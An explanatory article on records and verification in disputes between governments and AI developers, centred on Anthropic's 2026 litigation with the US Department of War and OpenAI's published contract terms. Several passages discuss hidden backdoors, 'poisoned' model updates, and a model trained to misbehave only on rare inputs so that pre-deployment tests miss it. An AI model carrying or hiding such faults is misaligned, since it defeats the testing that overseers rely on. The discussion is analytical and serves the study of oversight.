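# Record-keeping and verification in disputes between governments and AI developers over terms of use

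## How governments get AI models and which facts come into dispute

Governments buy general-purpose AI models from private companies, usually under contracts that limit what the buyer may do with them. Record-keeping and verification let the buyer and supplier establish what they agreed and what happened afterwards. They include the contract, stored records of use, technical checks on the software, and inspection by outsiders.

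An agreement on use can break down because the two sides want different rules, or because they would accept the same rule but disagree about what happened. For example, a supplier may believe that an agency used its model for something the contract forbids, while the agency denies it and neither has evidence the other would trust. Clearer drafting would not resolve this kind of dispute, because the disagreement is about the facts rather than the wording.

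The facts missing in these disputes can be very basic. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, was hearing a suit by the AI company Anthropic against the US Department of War (the Department of Defense took that name in September 2025). The judges ordered the parties to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them to the Department. They had to ask this even though US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024.

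### The supply chain and who sees what

Four parties are usually involved when a government uses an AI model. The developer trains the model and ends up with its weights, which are a very large file of numbers, and the software to run them. A cloud host operates the computers on which the model runs. A prime contractor holds the contract with the government and may build the model into its own product. The agency user types requests, called prompts, into that product and reads the model's responses, called outputs. One company can fill two of these roles, and an agency can also buy directly from the developer.

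Claude first became available for classified work through the data-analysis company Palantir. Scientific American reported that Anthropic made it available on a Palantir platform in late 2024, with a cloud security level up to "secret". In arrangements like this, the platform company accepts the developer's terms of use, and the person using the model may never have dealt with the developer.

When a developer runs its own commercial service, prompts arrive at computers it controls. The developer can scan the prompts, and it knows which version of the model answered because it chose the version. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene to stop it.

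A classified network is a government computer network for secret information, closed to people without clearance. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by a federal trial court in a parallel suit, gives the most detailed public account of a model on one. Anthropic hands a model to the Department or to a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Department test it before the Department approves it for operations. Anthropic responds to feedback but neither runs nor supervises the tests. The deployed model is static, so to change it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same testing.

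Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. A monitoring tool records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Much of this description comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector business. The government did not rebut it, which gives it some support, but less than an outside inspection of the network would.

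| | Commercial service run by the developer | Classified network, on the Claude pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, outputs, model version | The version it delivered; no prompts or risk scores |
| Cloud host | Amount of computing used; content only if the design allows it | The same, plus its own test results on each new model |
| Prime contractor | Often absent; otherwise whatever its product stores | Whatever its product stores, if the agency lets it look |
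| Agency user | Own prompts and outputs, and the version name on the screen | The same |

The rows for the host and the contractor can only be general because what those companies can read depends on who holds the encryption keys and who administers the software. Both may vary between deployments of the same model.

Secrecy alone does not shut the developer out either. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which OpenAI keeps running the "safety stack", the layer of filters around the model. OpenAI can update the classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into acceptable and suspect, and it has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that the Department keeps to the agreed limits. This is the company's own account, and it leaves open who may read individual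 prompts. The arrangement also shifts the problem of trust to the agency, which has to take the developer's word if the developer runs the filters and keeps their results.

### Usage policies and all-lawful-uses clauses

A usage policy is the developer's list, written into the contract, of things the customer may not do with the model. An all-lawful-uses clause lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. In the fall of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its usage policy with an all-lawful-uses clause. The policy for Department work was already looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without a human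 decision.

The government objects to a supplier ruling on its operations, for reasons of both authority and practical risk. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September ruling in the Department's favor, the D.C. Circuit majority took seriously the prospect that important military operations could fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

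That fear applies more to some kinds of limit than to others. Under the Claude pattern, the usage policy is a promise with no technical enforcement, so it cannot stop a running model. Training can stop one, because the model may have learned to refuse certain requests.

The developer objects to uses for which it thinks the model is unsafe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind, and the company feared that the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He presented the limits as engineering judgments about how these particular models fail. He accepted that military decisions belong to the Department, and Anthropic offered to help move the work to another supplier if the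 Department preferred one.

A developer that cannot see how the military uses its model is poorly placed to judge a particular operation, but an agency that did not train the model may know less than the developer about where it fails, even after testing it. A contract can also permit all lawful purposes and still prohibit certain uses, as OpenAI's agreement does.

Records are also necessary under an all-lawful-uses clause. The parties have to establish whether the office that ran a project had legal authority, while under a usage policy they may have to establish whether the project was mass surveillance. In both cases somebody needs to know who sent the requests, what the requests were, and what they were for.

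### Five kinds of disputed fact

Governments and AI developers dispute five kinds of facts: what the parties promised, how the agency used the model, which model ran, what the supplier can do to a deployed model, and what each side said or did after the disagreement began. Each kind requires different records, and the Anthropic litigation includes examples of all five.

Promises are hardest to verify when they were made, or seemed to be made, in a meeting. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, wrote in a memorandum of March 2, 2026 that Anthropic had claimed an approval role in operational decisions. Three weeks later he explained the claim. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The Northern District of California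 found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. An offer to grant exceptions can easily be taken as a demand for a veto. If both sides had agreed on a note of the meeting that week, there would at least be a shared record of what was said.

Only people with access to an agency's network can see firsthand how it uses a model. A developer without that access may learn of the use from a contractor, a leak or a newspaper. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a Washington Post report from March that Claude was in use in the war against Iran. Such a report can establish that a model had some part in a war, but not what anyone asked it to do, which determines whether the use complied with the contract.

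The meaning of other facts in a dispute can depend on which model ran. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and government lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode against Anthropic. The agency had been using the general commercial model, but the Department used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers. The refusals were therefore poor evidence of how the Department's model would behave.

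The D.C. Circuit wanted to know what power a supplier has over a deployed model, and the government's account of that power shifted. In a declaration of March 17, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His declaration of March 24 dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers later described the danger as "poisoned" updates, or replacement models with hidden faults. These claims need separate evidence. Engineers can test whether a company has a live connection to a network by examining the network, but they have to examine a new model to find out whether it has a hidden fault. The court accepted that many defense suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update without detection.

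Conduct after relations have soured also comes into dispute. The Department's formal finding that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, roughly a supplier that might sabotage its systems, is dated March 3. On March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael had also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a remark to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The administrative record, which contains the documents an agency had when it made its decision and is what a court reviews, did not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object. Such facts seldom determine whether anyone broke the contract, but a judge will rely on them in deciding whether a party acted in good faith.

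### Logs, custodians, hashes and auditors

A log is a stored record of events in the order they happened. A usage log for an AI model records the text, sender and time of each request, along with the model's response. Software writes the log automatically, and whoever administers the software can usually switch the log off, shorten it or edit it.

A record's custodian is whoever physically holds it and controls access to it. Custody matters as much as content, because a custodian can lose a record or decline to produce it. For example, the risk scores for Claude Gov might well be relevant to a dispute, but the developer is not their custodian.

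A hash is a short string, say 64 characters, that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash. An agency could therefore give a developer the hash of a secret log without revealing the log. If a judge with clearance opened the log two years later, the judge could compute the hash again and compare it with the developer's copy. A match would show that nobody had changed the log since the agency shared the hash, but not that the log was accurate to begin with.

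An auditor is a person or body outside the team under examination, with access to the team's records and a duty to report. An agency's own inspector general or a private firm with cleared staff can be an auditor. Someone who has access but no duty to report is not an auditor, and the duty is of little use if the team chooses what the auditor sees.

The difference between accuracy and completeness matters for all of these people and tools. A record is accurate if what it contains is right, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a user sends ten requests one morning and the log holds seven of them, each with the correct words, name and time. The log is accurate but incomplete. If the three missing requests were the ones that broke the contract, an auditor could check all seven entries and find nothing wrong. A matching hash of the file would prove only that nobody has changed those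 seven entries. To discover the gap, the auditor needs a count from another source, such as the cloud host's tally of responses, and even that count would not show what the missing requests contained.

### An invented agency

Staff at a hypothetical agency send 1,000,000 requests a day to a model on a classified network. The developer supplied the model through a prime contractor and cannot see into the network. The developer's usage policy prohibits only one use, mass surveillance of the country's own residents.

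Reading a million requests a day, at thirty seconds each, would take more than a thousand people working eight-hour days. Reading a single entry also would not always show whether a use was allowed. A request to match a list of names against phone records could belong to an investigation of six suspects under a warrant, or it could be one of thousands that together cover a city. And a log that held 999,900 of the day's million requests would be 99.99 percent complete but would still omit a hundred, which nobody could examine.

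Suppose a former employee of the contractor tells the developer that one office has been running residents' names through the model in bulk. The agency replies that every request was within the terms. The agency holds the log but is not allowed to show it to anyone who lacks clearance. The developer has the contract and a copy of the model it delivered, and the cloud host has a count of responses.

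## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

Unlike the invented agency and its developer, who disagree about how the agency used a model, Anthropic and the Department disagreed over a contract term. Anthropic did not claim in court that the Department had broken the usage policy. The facts they came to dispute were what Anthropic had asked for in a meeting, what one of its executives had said to a contractor, what the company could do to a model after delivering it, and how close the two sides were to a deal. Two federal courts ruled on these events within a month of each other, one for Anthropic and one for the Department.

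### From the 2025 agreement to the designations

For most of 2025 the Department treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. According to the Northern District of California, the Department's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were in force throughout.

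The two sides began discussing an all-lawful-uses clause that fall, during talks about Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Department AI platform. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth directed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

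On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no firm doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban on commercial activity.

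The Department produced the paperwork the following week. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated Monday, March 2. Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. The Department's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code, which Congress enacted in 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly and requires challenges under it to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on March 9.

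The first rulings in the two cases differed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI during a war.

### Whether Anthropic asked for an approval role

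In his memorandum, Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but he cited no date, speaker or document. In his declaration of March 24, he explained the claim by pointing to a conversation on December 4 about calling the company for exceptions. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied in her own declaration that the company had demanded any such role.

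The written evidence somewhat favors Anthropic. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4, and the government put 46 pages of this material into the administrative record. Judge Lin found no such demand in it. Amodei also wrote in his February 26 statement that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". But Amodei was an interested party writing for the public, and emails about contract language are weak evidence of what anyone said in a meeting.

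Both accounts of the meeting could be honest. If the usage policy flatly prohibits something a commander wants to do with the model, an offer to consider exceptions by telephone gives the commander a chance of being allowed to do it, so from Anthropic's side the offer loosens the contract. Michael was comparing the offer with an all-lawful-uses clause, under which the commander would not have to call anyone and no company employee could say no in the middle of an operation.

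Even so, Michael's later explanation is narrower than his memorandum. A reader of the memorandum would think Anthropic wanted a say in operations generally. But the exchange he later described was about exceptions to a prohibition, and an operation outside the two prohibited uses would not have needed a call. Hegseth had only the broader version when he made his determination.

The Washington Post reported a similar disagreement in February 2026. Michael had asked Amodei about a hypothetical case in which a nuclear missile was heading for the United States and the military wanted Claude's help to shoot it down. According to an unnamed defense official, Amodei answered that the Department could call Anthropic and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this account false and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

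The official was anonymous and may have been paraphrasing, and the spokesperson was defending an employer, so neither account deserves much weight alone. A dated contract draft would be better evidence. If the draft under negotiation at the time permitted missile defense, the military did not need to call anyone, regardless of what Amodei said. If the draft did not address missile defense, the answer would depend on whether a person or the model decided to fire, and on whether "lethal autonomous warfare" covers shooting at an uncrewed missile.

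Judge Lin's account of the evidence includes no minutes or agreed note of the December 4 meeting. Michael's description of the exchange reached the court more than three months later, when the two sides were already suing each other.

### What an executive said about the Venezuela operation

Michael complained in his memorandum that "Anthropic leadership" had questioned a military use of Claude. In his declaration of March 17, he narrowed the complaint to a remark that one unnamed executive had made to a software vendor.

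The D.C. Circuit's opinion connects the dispute with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's detailed account of the opinion, mentions press reports that Anthropic itself submitted to the court. They said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael wrote that the episode had raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software.

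The two sides agree on several facts here. Michael described the use as "clearly permitted" under the contract with the prime contractor, so nobody alleged a breach. Before the February 27 announcements, Amodei gave an assurance that Anthropic did not object, and the government did not dispute it. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. On this evidence, the remark was not an objection by the company, though the executive may well have been uneasy.

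What the executive meant remains in dispute, and the evidence for it is poor. The executive's words passed to someone at the contractor, and then to the Department, before Michael wrote about them. "Was Claude used in that operation?" could be a supplier's routine question about whether a product had performed well, a check on whether the use fell within the policy, or a moral complaint. Someone hearing it second-hand would have trouble telling which.

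Anthropic also had few other ways to find out. Its staff could not see the Department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded for them, so they had to ask someone who could see more. Michael then cited their inquiry as a reason to distrust the company. This gives a developer some incentive to stop asking, which would leave it knowing even less about how its model performs.

The contractor could have settled much of this with a record of the words used, such as an email, a chat message or a note of the call, or with a statement from the person who heard them. Judge Lin described no such evidence. The risk scores might have helped show whether anything in the operation's prompts resembled a prohibited use, but a score alone would not explain what the model did.

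### Whether Anthropic could disable or alter a deployed model

Michael's memorandum combined several distinct technical claims. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, that the model could "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways into a system).

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business. Ramasamy said that a deployed model is static, which rules out drift as well as remote interference. He also explained that, before deployment, testers give each new model prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with those of earlier models and of people.

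The Northern District of California called this evidence "unrebutted". The lack of rebuttal gives it some weight, because the government was well placed to contradict Ramasamy if he was wrong. The models run on systems that the Department and its contractors control, and their own engineers could look for a live connection back to Anthropic.

Within the month, the government stopped defending its claim about a shutdown in the middle of a battle, the most alarming danger in the memorandum on which Hegseth acted. Michael made the claim in his declaration of March 17 but left it out of his declaration of March 24. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and they relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing for an argument of their own.

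The risk of a "poisoned" replacement model is harder to dismiss. Judge Lin answered that the Department tests each model and decides when to install it, and that the government had produced no evidence that the testing was inadequate. Michael had also said that the Department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

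This answers the case the government presented well, but it does not prove that testing would reveal a hidden fault. Testers can try only a sample of prompts, and a developer that wanted to deceive them could train a model to misbehave only on a rare input.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said it had no back door and no "remote 'kill switch'", and the D.C. Circuit majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version. The majority reasoned that the Department could not avoid new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, the developer's power over the model comes from ordinary training, which Anthropic does not deny doing.

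Two of the judges had hinted at this at the oral argument in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply to any large AI model, including whichever one replaces Claude. In California the government conceded this, and its argument for singling out Anthropic rested on trust.

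Some records could have narrowed this dispute considerably: the Department's test results for each model, its audit findings, and a technical description of what connects to the deployed system. The Department or its cloud providers would have held nearly all of them. Judge Lin noted that nothing in the administrative record described, "even at a high level", how Anthropic could disable or affect Claude during an operation.

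### How close the two sides were to a deal

On March 2 Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" business negotiation to "an unacceptable national security threat". He sent Amodei the "very close" email on the morning of March 4, after reviewing Anthropic's latest draft with the Department's attorneys. He appears to have attached revised contract language, and he added that he was running out of time.

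The email was not in the administrative record that the government certified. The court had it because Anthropic, the recipient, had kept a copy. Judge Lin admitted it as evidence that the Department's stated reason was a pretext, but said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

The two documents can be read in several ways. Anthropic's reading is the obvious one, that the government would not rush to sign a contract with a company it suspected of sabotage. The government argued that if it had been punishing Anthropic for its public statements, it would have broken off the talks instead of continuing them. Judge Lin thought the government was working quietly toward a deal while publicly making an example of the company.

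The government's own filing makes it difficult to accept a more charitable reading, that Michael believed in the risk and thought the right contract term would remove it. The government's lawyers wrote that the Department feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the Department's terms on February 27. If signing a contract would not have removed the risk, it is hard to see why Michael was still seeking a signature on March 4.

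It is unclear how much the two sides still disagreed on when Michael wrote that they were "very close." Negotiators say this to keep the other side negotiating, and the remaining disagreement could have been over one adjective or the whole prohibition on surveillance. The drafts of March 3 and 4, with each side's changes marked, would show which. Judge Lin's ruling quotes the covering email but does not set out the clauses still in dispute, so readers cannot tell whether Michael had grounds for the optimism he expressed.

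### Two rulings on the same events

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27, 2026. She called the administrative record "slim". Michael's memorandum contained the government's entire rationale, and he had written it after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Every document supporting the designation dated from March 2 or 3 or came from the litigation, except a contractor's preliminary report on Anthropic dated February 26, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. She found no evidence of the alleged risks in that report.

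The dates affected the outcome. The government cited an internal message in which Amodei had harshly criticized the Department, but the press article reproducing it was dated March 4, and nothing suggested that Hegseth had known of the message when he acted on March 3, so it could not have been a reason for his action. The speed also counted against the government, because Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.

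She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Much of her evidence came from the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" when announcing the measures, and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply beforehand. The risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, which the company could have cleared up.

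She held that a supplier's open insistence on contract terms was not the covert sabotage that Congress meant section 3252 to address. The statute also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth had signed a sentence stating this, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative, and his letters to Congress omitted the discussion that the law requires. The Department's regulations assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was also the Department's negotiator.

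The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department on September 25, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. The quotations here come from Bot Mutiny's account. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude was a national security risk under the 2018 law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

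Under this reading, good intentions are irrelevant, so most of the disputed facts hardly matter, including what Amodei meant on December 4 and why an executive asked about Venezuela. The Department needs to show little more than that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models and may change them in the next version, and the company disputes neither point. A better record of the negotiations would probably not have changed the majority's view of the statute.

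The judges also differed over how much the Department had to find out before acting. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than undertake "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor, with its delay and cost. Good records of use would have made such an inquiry easier, but under the majority's approach he was not required to conduct one. Judge Lin, applying the narrower law, had treated the lack of any written record of alternatives being considered as a sign that nobody had considered them.

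According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received the notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it had sued. The majority held that any error in giving notice was harmless, because Anthropic then had a chance to respond and Hegseth considered its response before refusing on June 3 to change his mind. Judge Lin had been unwilling to assume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. Her view seems stronger on the facts, because the claim about shutting down a running model failed quickly once Anthropic could answer it, and by June Hegseth was defending a decision he had already announced publicly.

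Much of the conflict between the rulings comes from differences between the statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed on a question of fact, the government's motive. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had driven the government's actions. The majority found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation. That finding is hard to reconcile with government lawyers' statement to Judge Lin that the risk existed whatever the contract said.

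Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the oral argument she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. In her dissent, she interpreted "manipulate" using the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She believed Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

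Her reading would make the disputed facts central to the case again. A court deciding whether a supplier is deceptive needs to know what the supplier promised, what it disclosed about its training, and whether it ever secretly changed a model.

Both rulings stand for now. Judge Lin set aside the section 3252 designation, while the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Department's supply chain. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility.

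The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. A rehearing could change the meaning of "manipulate", but it is unlikely to establish what anyone said on December 4, because appeals judges work from the documents already filed and do not question witnesses.

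## Recording what was agreed

Anthropic and the Department apparently had no agreed note of their December 4 meeting, and such a note is hard to write after a lawsuit has begun. A government and a developer can avoid much of this trouble if, while still on good terms, they define each prohibited use in terms an outsider could check, keep minutes that both sides sign, write down exceptions and refusals, state which document prevails if two conflict, and deposit a sealed copy with a neutral party.

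### Defining a prohibited use

A clause is checkable if an outsider with the right records could tell whether someone had broken it. OpenAI's contract with the Department is a convenient example because the company published the main limits on February 28, 2026, and two more sentences on March 2. The full contract is not public, and definitions elsewhere in it could change what the published sentences mean.

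The February text prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, quotes Sarah Shoker, former lead of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objecting that words like "unconstrained" are "not a complete prohibition". Almost any government project has some constraint, such as a supervisor's approval or a limit on how long staff may keep the data. To show a breach, an auditor would have to show that no rule limited the monitoring, or that staff ignored the rules that did. The auditor would need the project's written authorization, the rules in force at the time, and the requests themselves. The clause also ends with "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws listed just before it, so the Department could argue that any monitoring those laws allow is already constrained.

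The phrase "private information" was also a problem because it left the Department free to use personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Axios. The March 2 sentences close that particular gap by covering "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The terms also bar the model from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The word "intentionally" makes purpose part of the breach. A usage log would show what an analyst typed, but evidence of purpose would have to come from tasking orders, project approvals and messages between staff. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of those users were American, the military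 would hold location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without having deliberately tracked any of them.

There is still a decent reason to include "intentionally". An agency that analyzes foreign data cannot always know in advance whether its own residents appear in it, so without the word it could breach the ban by accident. The parties could keep the word but require staff to record when they discover that a dataset covers more than a stated number of residents. Staff would then have to remove those residents' data or get a named official's approval to continue. After that, the agency would find it hard to call any further use unintentional, and an auditor would have a dated record to look for.

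The second March sentence states that "the Department understands" the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring". Laperruque points out that the government has long counted collecting data as surveillance, but not searching data it already holds. If an analyst asked the model to list everyone in a purchased dataset who attended a certain protest, the log would prove that the search happened, but the two sides could still disagree about whether it was a breach. The sentence mentions "use" of purchased data, which favors the stricter reading, but "tracking" and "monitoring" have no published definition. It is also odd to write such an important term as one party's understanding instead of as a prohibition.

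Finally, the contract requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws. Whether the Department has breached this term is partly a legal question, and the government's legal reasoning may be secret. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for believing that its purchases of personal data satisfy the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on them. OpenAI could therefore have a complete log and still not know whether the Department had complied. A contract could at least require each project to record the title and date of the legal opinion it relies on, even if the opinion stays classified.

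The invented agency and its developer could agree on something more precise than "mass surveillance", such as a rule that no project may use the model to identify, locate or profile more than 200 residents in any 30 days unless a court order names each of them. An auditor could check compliance by counting names and comparing them with court orders. When the former employee alleges that one office ran residents' names in bulk, both sides would know which figures to ask for. The number is arbitrary, and an office could stay under it by splitting one project into ten, so the contract would also have to define a project and require requests to be added up across offices. Some uses that the developer dislikes would still be allowed because they affect no more than 200 people.

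### Whether a later change in the law loosens the terms

OpenAI told its critics that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", and that the Department must therefore keep to those standards even if the laws change. Katrina Mulligan, who heads the company's national security partnerships, made the same argument in a post that Glover quotes.

The published wording gives this claim little support. A contract can refer to a law as it stood on a certain date or as it stands at the time of use. The published text gives a date for only one authority, Department Directive 3000.09 of January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing autonomous systems. The limit on autonomous weapons itself applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Department later dropped its own requirement and no statute imposed one, the limit would seem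 to lapse. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the names of statutes that Congress has amended many times, and do not fix a version. Other sentences refer to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives", which normally means whatever applies at the time.

OpenAI may be relying on an unpublished clause. The March prohibition is stronger than the February one because it names domestic surveillance directly, although it too opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". To get the result OpenAI describes, a drafter would write "as in force on February 28, 2026", attach copies of the laws and directives, and add that later changes may tighten the limits but not loosen them. The copies are useful because a department can withdraw or reclassify its own directives.

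### The fight over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

When the text of an agreement is unclear, people search the negotiators' papers for its intended meaning. Between 1985 and 1987, such a search led to a dispute between the Reagan administration and the US Senate.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 to limit defenses against nuclear missiles. In Article V, each promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A clarification called Agreed Statement D dealt with future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, and made limits on them "subject to discussion". *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) describes the two readings of these provisions. Under the traditional reading, Article V banned developing and testing all space-based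 systems, and Statement D concerned only fixed, land-based ones. Under the "broad interpretation", Article V covered only 1972 technology, so either country could develop and test a space laser and needed agreement only to deploy it.

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which would probably need tests in space. On October 6, 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the broad interpretation of the treaty on television. McFarlane wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane) to President Reagan* that this reading "came to light" as officials studied the treaty and its negotiating record to find the limits on the program. A permissive reading deserves some suspicion when officials find it while looking for room to do what the president wants, but it could still be right.

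Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser who had helped negotiate the treaty, gave them partial support the day after the broadcast. In *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, he wrote that the United States had sought strict controls on futuristic systems and that the Soviets had resisted, agreeing only reluctantly to limit deployment. He reported that the government's lawyers were divided and that officials had until then given Congress the strict reading. He saw little need to change that reading, since the planned five-year, $26 billion program complied with it. He warned that the American complaint about a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk depended on reading the treaty by its general purpose, which the broad reading did not do.

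Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued to Congress that the secret negotiating record showed no Soviet agreement to ban the testing of future systems, and that the Senate had been told this in 1972. The second claim proved wrong. Sofaer admitted that he had not personally reviewed the material on the 1972 hearings and attributed the error to "young lawyers" on his staff. He then argued that a president was not bound by much of what an earlier administration had told the Senate. Joseph Biden and John Ritch, who give this account in *The Treaty Power*, were both participants. Biden led the opposition to Sofaer's doctrine as a senator, and Ritch was on the staff of the Foreign Relations Committee.

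Senators could not test the first claim without the papers. Frye (1986) reports in *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* that it took many months to get them from the administration. The Senate then kept hundreds of pages in a special room in the Capitol. Nobody had defined what belonged in the record. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, found "a variety of documents of uneven quality", some only notes in a margin. In March 1987, seventeen months after McFarlane's announcement, Sofaer testified that documents were still turning up in boxes from storage.

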